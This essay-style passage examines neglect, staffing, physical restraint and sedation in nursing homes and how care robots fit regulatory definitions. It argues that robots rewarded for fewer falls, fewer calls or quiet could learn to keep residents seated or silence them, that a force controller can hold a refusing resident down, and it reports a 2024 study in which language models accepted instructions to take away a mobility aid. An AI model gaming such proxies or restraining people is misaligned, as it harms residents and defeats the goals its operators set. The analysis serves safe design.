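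Longer lists of care tasks help up to a point. "Offer a drink every two hours and note how much she takes" would catch most cases of thirst. "Ask about pain" works less well for a resident who can't find the word for it, so staff also need to watch her face and how she moves. "Talk to Mrs A, fifteen minutes" will get someone to talk to her for fifteen minutes, but may not give her company. Each added task covers a need that someone foresaw, but leaves less time for unforeseen needs.

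Regulators take seriously harms that no single item on a washing and feeding list would reveal. CMS's *Appendix PP State Operations Manual* (2025) gives surveyors the example of a resident who, through the cumulative effect of a home's failures, lost their religious and cultural identity, felt continually sad and humiliated, and "expressed a wish to die".

Preventing a robot from neglecting someone is harder than adding a missing term to its reward. A constraint like the one on Mrs A's wash can stop a robot from scalding, dropping or holding her, but a robot that stands motionless in the corridor also satisfies it. A rule against neglect makes standing still wrong in some situations, so designers have to decide which needs the robot must look out for, how sure it must be before it acts, and what it should do. The least demanding option is to call a carer.

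Even then, it is unclear how far the duty extends. Suppose a robot delivering linen passes an open door while Mrs A is lying on the floor. Its task has nothing to do with her, but its camera has recorded her. The regulation on assessment gives a home 14 days to assess a resident after it "determines, or should have determined" that a significant change has occurred. If surveyors reason about falls and thirst in the same way, a home with many cameras and bed sensors will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Manufacturers may prefer to give a linen robot no such duty, but the home might still have to explain why nobody looked at what the robot had recorded.

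### Missed care and the rules on staffing

Aides often know what a resident needs but lack the time to provide it. In a Canadian survey that Knopp-Sihota and colleagues published in 2015, three-quarters of nursing-home aides said they had left at least one task undone on their last shift because they lacked time. About half had not talked with residents, and about half had not helped them move about. The aides were reporting on themselves, but the pattern is believable, because conversation leaves no record and skipping a walk does no visible damage that day. Over months, though, skipped walks could produce the decline that the American rule forbids. Care can also be missing from a task that is completed, as it was in the observed bed baths.

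More staff would presumably help. A study that CMS sent to Congress in 2001 found that the care of long-stay residents was at risk in homes that provided less than about 4.1 hours of nursing care per resident per day. Well-staffed homes probably differ in other ways too, such as management, so the figure is better for identifying homes where care may be at risk than for predicting how much adding staff would improve it.

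In 2024 CMS adopted national minimums somewhat below that. GIV Healthcare's *CMS repeals 2024 nursing home staffing mandate* lists them as 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, plus a registered nurse on site around the clock. The minimums never took effect. A federal judge in Texas struck down the round-the-clock requirement, and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS scraps 24-hour RN rule for nursing facilities*, CMS did not appeal. Congress then barred enforcement of the staffing provisions until 30 September 2034, according to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. CMS (2025) repealed the minimums in December 2025, effective February 2026.

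Homes must still have a registered nurse on duty eight hours a day, seven days a week, and enough staff to meet residents' needs. Requiring "enough" staff is sensible because needs vary between homes, but the requirement is very hard to enforce before something has gone wrong.

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) gives Japan's basic staffing requirement as one care worker or nurse for every three residents. In 2021 Japan's health ministry relaxed the separate rules on night staffing for some nursing homes that had sensors for every resident. Since April 2024 it has also let certain assisted-living homes go down to 0.9 staff per three residents if they use monitoring devices and other technology, reorganise the work, and show in a trial that care has not suffered and staff are not under more strain.

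If each full-time post is 40 hours a week, the relaxation removes about eleven minutes of staff time per resident per day, or three of the thirty posts in a home with ninety residents. This is harmless if the technology saves that much time. If it doesn't, the Canadian survey suggests that staff will cut conversation and walking first.

### What changed in homes that bought robots

The best evidence on whether robots help comes from two surveys of Japanese nursing homes, in early 2020 and in 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), a working paper published in a journal in 2025, compared changes in the number of robots with changes in staffing and care. Homes that added robots used physical restraint less and had fewer pressure sores. A Cato Institute brief by the same researchers adds that this was especially true of monitoring robots. ITIF's *Robot adoption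 in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) puts the reduction in pressure sores at 26% and reports 7% fewer falls at night.

There are plausible reasons for this. If staff get an alert when Mrs A sits up, they have less reason to keep her from getting out of bed. Transfer aids make it easier to move and turn people, and Lee and colleagues found that staff effort shifted towards tasks that need a human touch.

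Staff were also less likely to leave. The Cato brief reports that a 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.24% more employees overall. Homes had 7.7 monitoring robots on average in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people. Most of the additional staff were non-regular employees, who often work part-time. According to Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, demand rose for less experienced employees and fell for more experienced ones.

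That last change could reduce neglect or increase it. An aide who stays for a second year has time to learn that Mrs A goes quiet when her hip hurts. A home that replaces an experienced full-time aide with two newcomers on short shifts loses some of that knowledge, even though its staff count goes up.

One unfavourable result was that mobility robots were associated with more falls. The researchers suggest that frail residents may get into difficulty when they use new machines to move around. It's also possible that people fell more because they walked more. Measuring falls per hour of walking would help to separate these explanations. Residents who sit all day rarely fall, and the rule on decline exists partly to stop homes from preventing falls by keeping people in chairs. Rewarding a robot only for fewer falls could easily teach it to keep people seated.

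None of these associations proves that robots caused the change, because homes that buy robots differ from those that don't. In earlier data described in the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021), homes with robots were 10% more likely to have a human-resources manager, and more of them said they tried to raise wages to keep staff. Following the same homes over time removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but not the effect of changes such as a new director who arrives in 2021, buys sensors and tells staff to stop using physical restraints. The pandemic also fell between the two surveys, and the homes reported their own outcomes, which is a known weakness of nursing-home data.

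Eggleston and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in a separate study of about 860 homes in 2017. Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise different numbers of care robots, for administrative reasons that seem to have had little to do with how well individual homes were doing. The researchers used those plans as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that changes how likely a home is to have robots but should not otherwise affect its staffing. If homes in generous prefectures have more staff, robots are the likely reason. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* reports that homes that adopted robots had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, all of them non-regular staff, and less difficulty keeping people.

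This is stronger evidence that robots can help with staffing, provided that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots. It doesn't cover restraint or pressure sores. The results also apply mainly to homes that bought a robot because of the subsidy, which typically paid half the price, up to a maximum of 100,000 yen. That maximum is only about a tenth of today's price for a new Hug lifting frame, so the subsidy probably persuaded more homes to buy cheap devices than expensive ones.

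### The work that robots add

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in one Japanese care home studying the use of three robots: Hug, Paro (a seal-shaped companion) and Pepper (a small humanoid). He first observed how staff gave care without robots, then how they used them, and finally what happened after the robots had left. He describes the study in *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, and calls the attempts to introduce the robots failures.

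The robots were meant to save labour, but the home's director concluded that none of them had saved enough. In a passage in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, Wright observes that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean, start and operate them, explain them to residents again and again, watch them in use, and put them away. None of this work would be on Mrs A's list, but staff would still need time for it.

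Wright's account is compatible with the surveys. He studied one home, where the robots arrived for a trial, while Lee and colleagues counted robots that hundreds of homes had chosen to acquire. More importantly, the clearest benefits in the surveys came from monitoring devices, and Wright's three robots included none. A bed sensor needs little attention until it sounds an alarm, whereas Pepper can't lead an exercise class unless someone fetches it and encourages people to join. The Japanese ministry's survey is consistent with this, since owners gave up transfer devices far more often than monitoring devices.

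Lifting aids can still be worthwhile in a home that keeps using them. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a case study from a Japanese nursing home, cites a report that about half of the facilities with robotic equipment don't seem to use it effectively. It also describes earlier work by the same team, in which carers who used transfer equipment over a long period spoke to residents more often, and both smiled more. Talking is easier for a carer who isn't straining to hold someone up. Small studies of this kind can't show how often that happens, but they measure changes in how carers and residents interact, which a count of completed transfers would miss.

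Wright has also argued that robots could make it easier to bring in migrant carers while making care work more precarious and less valued. The growth in non-regular staff in the Japanese data doesn't confirm this, but it is what we would expect if he were right. The relaxed staffing ratio could also make robots harder to give up. The director in Wright's study could stop using the robots and carry on with the staff he had, but a home that had already cut three of its thirty posts would have to recruit replacements in a country that is short of carers.

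## Physical restraint

A nursing home that is short of carers can save time by keeping residents in their chairs, because someone who can't get up won't fall on the way to the toilet or wander into a neighbour's room. American nursing homes once did this so routinely that in 1987 Congress gave residents a right not to be restrained this way. Regulators have since had to decide which belts, rails, alarms and kinds of holding by staff the right covers. Their definition suits robots unusually well because it depends on the effect on the resident, regardless of the device used or the intent behind it.

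### The American definition

Surveyors use tag F604, the entry on physical restraint in Appendix PP. The April 2025 text, CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025), defines a physical restraint as any manual method, device, equipment or material that is attached or adjacent to the resident's body, that the resident cannot remove easily, and that restricts the resident's freedom of movement or normal access to their own body.

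*Attached or adjacent* covers more than straps. CMS's examples include a chair placed so close to a wall that the resident can't get up, a concave mattress she can't climb out of, and a tightly tucked sheet. Holding a resident by hand also counts, because "manual method" means using body contact to hold or limit someone's voluntary movement. A locked door at the end of the corridor isn't adjacent to the resident's body, and surveyors assess it under a separate tag for involuntary seclusion.

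A resident *cannot remove* a device *easily* unless she can take it off intentionally, in the same way that staff applied it. Mrs A's neighbour with the broken hip can press the button on a lap belt, so the belt does not restrain him. Mrs A can't work out the buckle, and wriggling under the belt and sliding to the floor would not count as removing it. When a home claims that a resident can release a device, the surveyor has staff ask her to show how, without telling her what to do.

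Whether something restricts a person's movement depends on what that person could otherwise do. CMS defines freedom of movement as any change in the place or position of the body, or part of it, that the person is physically able to control. A deep armchair doesn't restrict standing for someone who can't stand, but it may stop her from shifting her hips, which she needs to do to protect her skin. Mitts leave a woman free to walk, but they count as a restraint because they limit "access to her own body", for example by preventing her from scratching her nose.

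CMS gives holding down a resident during care that she is resisting or refusing as an example of physical restraint. A carer who pins Mrs A's wrist to finish washing under her arm has therefore restrained her, even if the hold lasted only half a minute and the skin needed cleaning.

### Effects, intentions and alarms

Whether a device is a restraint depends partly on the resident. A man who can get up alone may use a partial bed rail to pull himself upright, and for him it is an aid. Full rails around Mrs A's bed are a restraint, because she can't lower them and can't safely get out past them. For a third resident, who has no voluntary movement, rails may not be a restraint, because they take away nothing that she controls. They may still be dangerous. CMS warns that such a resident's weight and involuntary movements may shift her towards the edge, where she can become trapped.

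CMS expects homes to know what effects their devices have on residents, and counts a restraining effect whether or not anyone intended it. *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs*, a review of attempts to reduce restraint, instead uses an international consensus definition that covers equipment which "deliberately prevents or is deliberately intended to prevent" movement. A carer who chose a beanbag chair purely for comfort could say that she had restrained nobody under that definition, but under CMS's approach she has restrained any resident who can't get out of it. An effect test is also easier to apply to a robot, because nobody has to establish what the robot intended. If only the manufacturer's intentions mattered, almost nothing the robot did would count as restraint.

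The effect test is stretched furthest by movement alarms, such as pressure pads, bedside mats, clips on clothing and infrared beams, which alert staff when a resident moves. CMS treats an alarm as a restraint if the resident is afraid to move in case she sets it off. This stretches the definition, because nothing is holding her and an infrared beam is hardly "attached" to her, but a resident who lies still all night for fear of the noise has lost the same movement as one behind bed rails. CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023) instructs surveyors to ask the resident how the alarm makes her feel and whether it changes how she moves.

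CMS is concerned here with alarms that residents can hear. A bed sensor that silently alerts a carer's phone avoids the noise, which may be one reason Japanese homes with monitoring robots reported less restraint. But if a carer hurries in after every alert and tells Mrs A to lie down, she may learn to keep still anyway. A companion robot that says "Please sit down, Mrs A" whenever she leans forward is also an audible movement alarm, and a home that counts only belts and rails as restraints would miss its effect.

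### What "convenience" means

The law forbids restraint for discipline or convenience. *Discipline* means acting to punish or penalise a resident, so it depends on purpose. CMS defines *convenience* as the result of any action that changes a resident's behaviour so that she requires less effort or care, and that is not in her best interest. Restraint can therefore count as convenience even if staff did not intend to make their work easier.

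Both parts of the definition are necessary. Mrs A would take less work to care for if she learned to wash her own face again, which would be good for her, or if she stopped pressing her call button because nobody came, which would not. "Best interest" could still be a large loophole, because a manager can argue that a belt is in Mrs A's interest if it keeps her from falling. CMS mostly closes this loophole by taking the use of a restraint as a sign of discipline or convenience if the device doesn't treat a medical symptom.

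In one of CMS's examples, staff put a man in a beanbag chair every afternoon while they looked after other residents. He could walk, but he had fallen when standing up. Staff did not realise that the beanbag was a restraint and never assessed him for one. He told the surveyor that he felt humiliated, especially because he enjoyed talking with the other residents and couldn't get up to join them. CMS grades this as actual harm.

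The reasons staff give for such restraints are often honest. They are too busy to watch everyone, or the resident forgets that she can't walk safely and won't wait for help, or temporary staff don't know how to approach her. CMS lists all of these as possible signs that a restraint is used for staff convenience, along with holding down the arms and legs of a confused, combative resident to complete her care. It distinguishes this from briefly holding someone in an emergency solely to give immediate medical care that a practitioner has ordered, a category that does not include a routine wash.

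Most homes buy robots partly to save effort, which the definition doesn't prohibit. A lifting aid, for example, protects a carer's back without changing the resident's behaviour. Saving effort becomes a concern when it depends on changing how the resident behaves. Suppose a designer rewards a night robot for reducing calls to staff. The robot would be rewarded if it learned that Mrs A was thirsty and brought her a drink she could manage, but it would also be rewarded if she simply gave up calling.

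### When a home may restrain someone

American rules permit a restraint only to treat a medical symptom, which CMS defines broadly as an indication or characteristic of a physical or psychological condition. A delirious man who keeps tearing at a surgical wound might qualify for mitts. The home must then be able to show that it has met further conditions:

1. A practitioner has ordered that specific type of restraint, and clinical records support the order.
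2. Staff have tried less restrictive measures, and these have not worked.
3. The resident or her representative knows the risks and benefits of each option, and can refuse the restraint or withdraw consent at any time.
4. Staff use the least restrictive restraint for the least time, and have written down who may apply it, how long they expect to need it and when they will release it.
5. Staff monitor her directly, and she has a way to call them. They still see to her meals, drinks, position, hygiene and trips to the toilet.
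6. Staff keep reassessing whether she needs the restraint, and work towards ending it.

The requirement for a medical symptom is a constraint, because no amount of saved time makes up for the lack of a symptom. "Least restrictive" and "least time" are objectives that apply only once the constraint is satisfied. If a home instead had only to keep restraint low on average, it could belt Mrs A into her chair every afternoon and offset her restraint against residents who were never restrained.

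A doctor's order alone does not justify a restraint either. CMS gives the example of a woman with dementia who arrived from hospital after a fall, with an order for a lap belt whenever she was in her wheelchair. The order listed no symptom, and the doctor told the surveyor that staff had asked for it because she fell. She sat in the belt from breakfast until bedtime. She pulled at it and called for help, but nobody took her to the toilet or changed her position. When the evening shift put her to bed, the skin over her tailbone was red and her pad was soaked with urine. Her record showed that her mobility and continence had declined since she arrived.

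Relatives often ask for restraint because they fear a fall. Neither they nor the resident can insist on it, and the home must refuse unless the restraint would treat a symptom. The home also may not seek their permission for an unnecessary restraint. CMS has heard of staff telling families that a belt will prevent falls, and it advises surveyors to consider whether the staff were acting for their own convenience. Consent obtained this way shows mainly that the family believed the staff. The family's refusal therefore carries much more weight than its agreement, which makes sense if the right to be free from unnecessary restraint belongs to the resident.

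CMS generally doesn't count falls as a symptom that warrants restraint, because it finds no evidence that restraints, including bed rails and movement alarms, prevent falls, and because falls in restraints often cause worse injuries, such as strangulation. In its most serious example, a man kept falling after meals as he tried to get from his wheelchair into bed. The record showed that he had repeatedly asked staff to help him lie down after eating. They strapped him into the wheelchair instead, promising to put him to bed once they had finished in the dining room. He tried to stand with the belt on, and the chair tipped over. He broke his hand and had bleeding around the brain. Staff could have met the need behind his falls by helping him to bed before finishing in the dining room.

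If a resident's violent behaviour poses an imminent danger, such as an attack on others, staff may apply a restraint as a last resort before a practitioner has ordered it. The risk of a future fall doesn't qualify for this exception. Staff must get the order while they are applying the restraint or immediately afterwards. They must also watch the resident throughout, look for a cause such as infection or pain, tell the resident's representative and remove the restraint as soon as the danger ends.

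CMS also bars surveyors from rating an unjustified restraint at the lowest of the four severity levels normally available for deficiencies, potential for minimal harm. An unjustified belt restraint that has so far done no visible damage still counts as having the potential for more than minimal harm.

### How restraint fell after 1987

When Congress passed the Nursing Home Reform Act, staff widely accepted restraint as a way to manage residents who wandered or seemed agitated. The Council on Scientific Affairs, a medical advisory body, put the national rate at an estimated 41% before the rules took effect in 1990 and about 20% afterwards. Sirin, Castle and Smyer, in *Risk Factors for Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes*, found restraint in 36% of their 1990 sample, 26% in 1993 and 17% in 1996, although the last sample came from a different survey. The longest series is in CMS's *Release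 of Report* (2008), which gives the share of residents whom homes restrained every day:

| Year | Residents in daily restraints |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 21.1% |
| 1994 | 20.1% |
| 1997 | 14.9% |
| 2000 | 10.0% |
| 2003 | 8.5% |
| 2007 | 5.0% |

All three sources show a large fall in restraint, but their figures don't match exactly, partly because CMS counts only daily restraint. A resident whom carers hold down for a bath twice a week would not appear in its series. The numbers also come from inspection data and from assessments that the homes complete themselves.

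It is harder to say how much of the decline the law caused. In CMS's data, daily restraint barely changed from 1991 to 1994, when the rules were already in force, and then halved in six years. CMS credits better enforcement and research, but above all the staff and advocates who developed other ways to care for residents. CMS did not adopt restraint as a quality measure until late 2003, after most of the decline, so the measure can't have been the main cause. Habit seems to have mattered a lot. In 2008, average restraint rates were below 2% in eight states and still above 10% in one, and differences in residents' health can't easily explain such a wide gap.

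*Restraint reduction reduces serious injuries among nursing home residents* (Neufeld, 1999) describes a two-year effort to reduce restraint in 16 homes with 2,075 beds in four states. Staff received training, followed by quarterly visits from consultants. Restraint fell from 41% of residents to 4%. Moderate and serious injuries fell from 7.5% to 4.4%, contrary to the old argument that less restraint would mean more injuries. Serious injuries also declined among the 859 residents who were in restraints at the start, once staff discontinued the restraint orders. But minor injuries and falls increased.

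That increase complicates CMS's unqualified statement that no evidence shows restraints prevent falls. People who are free to stand up will sometimes fall, and a belt may well prevent some of those falls while making others much worse. Neufeld's programme would therefore count as a failure if a manager or robot tracked all falls, but as a success if they tracked serious injuries. Neufeld's study had no comparison group, so other changes in the homes may have contributed to either result.

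Studies with comparison groups are more reassuring about falls. In *Relationship between physical restraint removal and falls and injuries*, researchers watched residents for 72 hours to see who was still restrained. Residents whose restraints had been removed fell no more often than those who remained restrained, and were less likely to have minor injuries from falls. The group without restraints had only 38 people, and staff presumably chose the safest candidates for removal, although the researchers adjusted for some differences.

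*Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* (Möhler, Richter and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 trials with 19,003 participants. Four trials tested programmes that changed a home's policy and trained "champions" to help colleagues avoid restraint. In these homes, about 14% fewer residents were restrained at least once, and 46% fewer were restrained with belts. The programmes seemed to make little or no difference to falls and injuries, though the reviewers had low confidence in that result. They probably made no difference to prescriptions of drugs that alter behaviour. Teaching staff about restraint had uncertain effects. In one trial, which is relevant to fall-prediction software, giving staff information about each resident's risk of falling may not have reduced restraint.

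### England, Australia and Japan

The other three countries also start from a presumption against restraint, but they draw its boundaries differently.

| Country | What counts | What can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Something on or next to the body that the person can't easily remove and that restricts movement or access to the body | A medical symptom, or imminent danger from violent behaviour |
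| England | Force or threats to overcome resistance, or any restriction of liberty of movement | Preventing harm to the person, in proportion to the risk |
| Australia | A practice that has the effect of restricting rights or freedom of movement | Preventing harm to the person or others, as a last resort |
| Japan | Restricting a resident's movements, for example with belts or bed rails | Imminent danger to the person or others, with no alternative, for a short time |

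In England, section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers the restraint of people who lack capacity to make the decision in question. A carer restrains someone if she uses or threatens force to do something the person resists, or if she restricts the person's liberty of movement, whether or not the person resists. The Act protects her from liability for an act "intended to restrain" only if she reasonably believes the act is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the act is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. The Act's official notes include putting a seat belt on someone in a car and pulling someone away from the road as examples of restraint, so the term covers a wide range of acts, some of them easy to justify.

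The barrister Ruck Keene (2026) explains in *Deprivation of liberty* that the restraint must also be in the person's best interests. Section 6 doesn't cover preventing harm to others, which other law governs. Deprivation of liberty is more serious and belongs with consent. Ruck Keene adds that being allowed to restrain someone doesn't mean one should.

Suppose Mrs A's sore skin has become infected and she still fights off every wash. An English carer might lawfully hold her wrist for a moment if nothing gentler had worked and the infection was serious enough. In the US, the same hold is on CMS's list, so the carer would need a medical justification, an order and supporting records. The English rule fits the individual case better, but it requires someone present to judge whether the force is proportionate. A robot's designer would have to estimate the likelihood and seriousness of harm in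 advance, and errors in those estimates would affect whether the robot used force.

Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, in force since November 2025, comes closest to a pure effect test. Section 17 defines a restrictive practice as one that "has the effect of restricting the rights or freedom of movement" of an individual (quoted in Moore, 2025). The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Restrictive practices in aged care* lists five types: chemical, environmental, mechanical and physical restraint, and seclusion. A home may use them only as a last resort, in the least restrictive form, for the shortest possible time and with lawful consent, according to a factsheet from Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025). According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Restrictive practices and informed consent in aged care*, consent isn't required in emergencies, and a substitute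 decision-maker can consent for a resident. Consent therefore has a larger formal role than in the United States, but it still can't justify a restrictive practice when there is no harm to prevent.

Japan has prohibited physical restraint in care homes since its long-term care insurance began in 2000, except in an emergency when nothing else can protect the life or body of the resident or someone else. Health ministry guidance allows restraint only if the danger is imminent, there is no alternative, and the restraint is temporary. The last condition would make it very hard to justify belting a resident into a chair every afternoon for months, whatever the diagnosis. The three conditions are short enough for a tired night carer to remember, but someone still has to decide what counts as imminent, and a carer alone with thirty residents has fewer alternatives than one with a colleague nearby.

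### An arm across the lap

Suppose a robot holds its arm across Mrs A's lap while she sits on the toilet, partly as a handrail and partly so that she won't stand up alone. The arm is next to her body and blocks her from rising, so under the American definition it is a restraint unless she can remove it easily.

Staff fasten a belt by hand, and a resident can unfasten it the same way, but Mrs A can't operate the motor that moves the robot's arm into place. The nearest equivalent to a belt she can unfasten would be an arm that swings away when she pushes it lightly. An arm that opens on a spoken command would restrain her if she couldn't remember the command. A designer can test this as surveyors do, by asking her to get up without telling her how to move the arm. The designer needs to repeat the test at different times of day, because someone who manages it in the morning may be too tired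 or confused at night.

Some common safety features would fail this check. A robot that stops as soon as it detects unexpected contact is less likely to crush anyone, but if its arm stops across a resident's lap, it stays there. The same is true of an arm whose brakes lock when the power fails. Making the whole arm go limp is dangerous if she is leaning on it. A better design would support her weight when she presses down but give way when she pushes forward, even without power.

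### A doorway and a walker

At three in the morning, a robot stands in Mrs A's doorway to stop her wandering into the corridor. She can still walk around her room, so the robot is not next to her body for most of the night, and a surveyor would probably consider involuntary seclusion before physical restraint. In England, the robot restricts her liberty of movement. In Australia, it would be an environmental restraint, which *Restrictive practices*, from the aged-care research centre ARIIA, describes as limiting access to areas, items or activities.

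The same thing could happen by accident, for example if a robot delivering linen waits in the doorway for ten minutes because a trolley is blocking the corridor. England's conditions fit this case poorly because they concern acts that someone intends as restraint, but the Australian wording doesn't mention intention. A simple remedy is to program the robot not to stop in doorways and to back away when someone approaches.

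Suppose a robot tidying the room moves Mrs A's walker into the corner because a fall-prevention program has classified it as a tripping hazard. She can't walk without it, so she has lost nearly all her freedom of movement. The American definition of physical restraint, read literally, misses this case because nothing is attached or adjacent to her body. A surveyor would have to rely on other rules, such as the duty to support her mobility or the ban on depriving her of goods she needs. Australia's definition covers the case directly because it includes the word "items". A designer who copied only the American definition into a robot's constraints would leave out one of the easiest ways to immobilise an old person.

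Language models have already accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether several highly rated models would accept instructions that a robot might receive in ordinary language, including harmful ones. The models also accepted other dangerous instructions, and every model failed the safety assessment. The researchers tested only the models' written responses, not robots acting on them.

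The result is now mostly of historical interest, because much more capable models have replaced those of 2024. A current model may well refuse "take away her walker". The tidying robot is a harder test because nobody gives it a harmful instruction. When told to "clear the floor", it would have to work out that Mrs A needs one of the objects there to get to the toilet.

### A grip that tightens when she struggles

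A robot is washing Mrs A's forearm and has to keep it still. Along one direction, the arm's motion follows

*m* × *a* = *u* + *f*,

where *m* is the mass of the forearm, *a* its acceleration, *u* the robot's force and *f* Mrs A's. To hold a still arm in place, the robot needs *a* = 0, and therefore *u* = −*f*. If she pulls away with 20 newtons, it must pull back with 20, and if she pulls with 60, it must pull back with 60. A control engineer calls *f* a *disturbance*, meaning an unwanted influence that a good controller cancels. But if Mrs A is pulling because she wants to stop, the controller is holding her down during care that she is refusing, which is on CMS's list. The better it works as a controller, the more completely it restrains her.

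Reinforcement learning can produce the same behavior without anyone writing the equation. Miller and colleagues' robot, for example, learned a tighter hold from training with random pushes. Because these pushes were unrelated to anything the robot had done, and none of them was meant to end the task, the robot could gain nothing in training by treating them as objections.

The American definition helps to separate a spasm from a refusal because it protects *voluntary* movement. Holding a resident through a struggle restricts movement she controls, while holding her safely through a spasm does not. To tell the two apart, a robot would need to use her words, her face and what happened just before she moved, such as a cold cloth touching her skin.

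Even then, the robot will sometimes be unsure whether she is refusing, and which mistake is safer depends on where she is. During a wash in bed, the robot should loosen its hold and call a carer. If it mistook a spasm for a refusal, the wash is delayed. Halfway through a lift, letting go could kill her, so the robot should support her steadily, lower her to the nearest safe surface and then release her. CMS did not write its exceptions for this situation, but a surveyor would have much more reason to accept a hold that lasts only until she is safe than one that continues until she reaches the wheelchair because that was the robot's goal.

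The simulation would therefore need some simulated people who push because they want the robot to stop, and who keep pushing until it does. Once they start, the robot should earn no further reward for progress towards the chair, and only a safe return should count as success. This training could teach a robot to respond to resistance, but its designers would still have to decide which refusals it must obey and who may overrule a refusal.

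## Calming people with drugs or companion robots

A nursing home can also give Mrs A a drug that makes her drowsy, to stop her from getting up or fighting off a wash. American rules treat this as restraint too, but its goal is harder to criticise than that of a belt, because her carers, her family and usually Mrs A herself would like her to be calm. Companion robots often serve the same goal. But she may be calm either because nothing is wrong or because she has given up telling anyone what is wrong.

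### Chemical restraint after the 2025 revision

Surveyors check calming drugs under tag F605 of Appendix PP. CMS defines a *chemical restraint* as any drug that staff use for discipline, or that makes a resident easier to care for, when she does not need it for a medical symptom. As with belts and beanbags, a drug that has this effect counts as a restraint even if nobody intended it.

CMS rewrote F605 in 2025. Under the new text, a drug approved for a resident's symptom may still not be "required" to treat it, because staff should first have tried something less dangerous. If they didn't, and the drug subdues the resident, they have restrained the resident. In one of CMS's examples, a resident resists a bath and pinches staff. Staff don't ask why, and they give the resident a drug before the next bath. In another, a resident who could walk and eat unaided keeps wandering into other people's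 rooms. Staff are too busy to keep watch, so they ask the doctor for a drug. The surveyor finds the resident hard to wake and in need of help with eating. CMS grades this second case as immediate jeopardy, its most serious level.

A *psychotropic drug* is any drug that affects brain activity associated with mental processes and behaviour. Antipsychotics, antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and sleeping pills always count. Others, such as antihistamines and the epilepsy drug valproic acid, count when a home seems to be using them as a substitute for one of those four. According to Consumer Voice's *Summary of CMS’s Revised Guidance for Nursing Home Surveyors*, a campaign that began in 2011 to reduce antipsychotics led to more use of other sedating drugs. Some homes also hid antipsychotic use behind false diagnoses. In its *Revised Long-Term Care (LTC) Surveyor Guidance* (2025), CMS responded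 partly by extending the meaning of "convenience" to cover drugs that cause symptoms of sedation.

### Distress as a message

CMS no longer treats shouting or hitting simply as a behaviour problem. It uses the phrase "expressions or indications of distress", which it defines as a person's attempt to communicate unmet needs, discomfort or thoughts that she may be unable to put into words. Before turning to a drug, staff must look for causes that they could deal with directly:

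- *Medical causes* include pain, infection, severe constipation, dehydration and the side effects of other drugs.
- *Causes in her surroundings* include hunger, thirst, noise, an unfamiliar carer or a change in her routine.
- *Psychological causes* include loneliness, taunting, abuse, and fear that comes from a misunderstanding, such as not recognising the place as her home.

CMS also counts apathy and withdrawal as expressions of distress, so a robot that listens only for raised voices would miss many of them.

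The passage introducing these causes contains a drafting error. It requires homes to ensure that the behaviour that led to a drug is not "upsetting to the resident or a safety concern". Read literally, this rules out drugs in exactly the cases where CMS elsewhere allows them. Surveyors can work out what CMS meant from the rest of the tag, but a program that applied the sentence as written would do the opposite of what CMS intended.

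Elsewhere the tag says that a drug may be justified if the behaviour endangers someone or the resident is in significant distress, and if other approaches have failed or would be medically unsuitable. A diagnosis alone isn't enough. In *2025 Updates to CMS Surveyor Guidance on Psychotropic Drug Use*, the pharmacist Ryan Carnahan (2025) interprets the standard as justifying antipsychotics in dementia only for hallucinations, delusions, aggression or severe agitation that put someone in danger, though severe distress to the resident can count as danger. The caution is reasonable, since these drugs raise the risk of falls, strokes and death.

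### Tapering the dose and telling the resident

Once a resident is taking a psychotropic drug, the home must attempt *gradual dose reduction*. Staff lower the dose in small steps and watch whether the symptoms return, to find out whether she could manage on less or none. A home can comply by trying this in two separate quarters of the first year, at least a month apart. A doctor may rule out an attempt, for example because symptoms came back last time, but must record why it would probably harm her.

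Carnahan warns that "resident stable" is unlikely to be accepted as a reason for not trying to lower the dose. A stable resident could be doing well because of the drug, doing well without needing it, or too drowsy to show that anything is wrong, and lowering the dose is the main way to find out which. CMS is even stricter about drugs that staff give "as needed". These orders normally lapse after 14 days, and a doctor or other prescriber who wants to renew one for an antipsychotic must examine the resident in person rather than rely on a report from the staff.

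Before a resident starts a psychotropic drug or has the dose increased, the home must explain the drug's benefits, its risks, including the most serious official warnings, and the alternatives. The resident may decline. Carnahan thinks most of the revised tag restates old rules but that the explicit consent requirement is new. CMS allows the home to inform "the resident, family, and/or resident representative", so the home may give the explanation to Mrs A's daughter by telephone. The law of capacity determines whether the daughter can consent on Mrs A's behalf.

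### Rewarding quiet

The rules on investigation reflect a more general argument, which applies to people and machines alike:

1. Agitation sometimes expresses a need that someone could meet.
2. A measure of quiet goes up whether the carer meets the need or only stops the person expressing it.
3. Stopping the expression is often quicker.
4. So a carer rewarded for quiet is often rewarded for silencing people.

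Suppose Mrs A is calling out at two in the afternoon. Her carer earns 10 points if she is quiet by three, and loses 1 point for every ten minutes of staff time. Finding out that her hip hurts, fetching the nurse and treating the pain takes forty minutes, so it scores 6. Giving her a sedative or putting a robot seal in her lap takes ten minutes, so either one scores 9. The score doesn't depend on whether her pain is treated, and the dementia assistant's penalty for anger has the same weakness.

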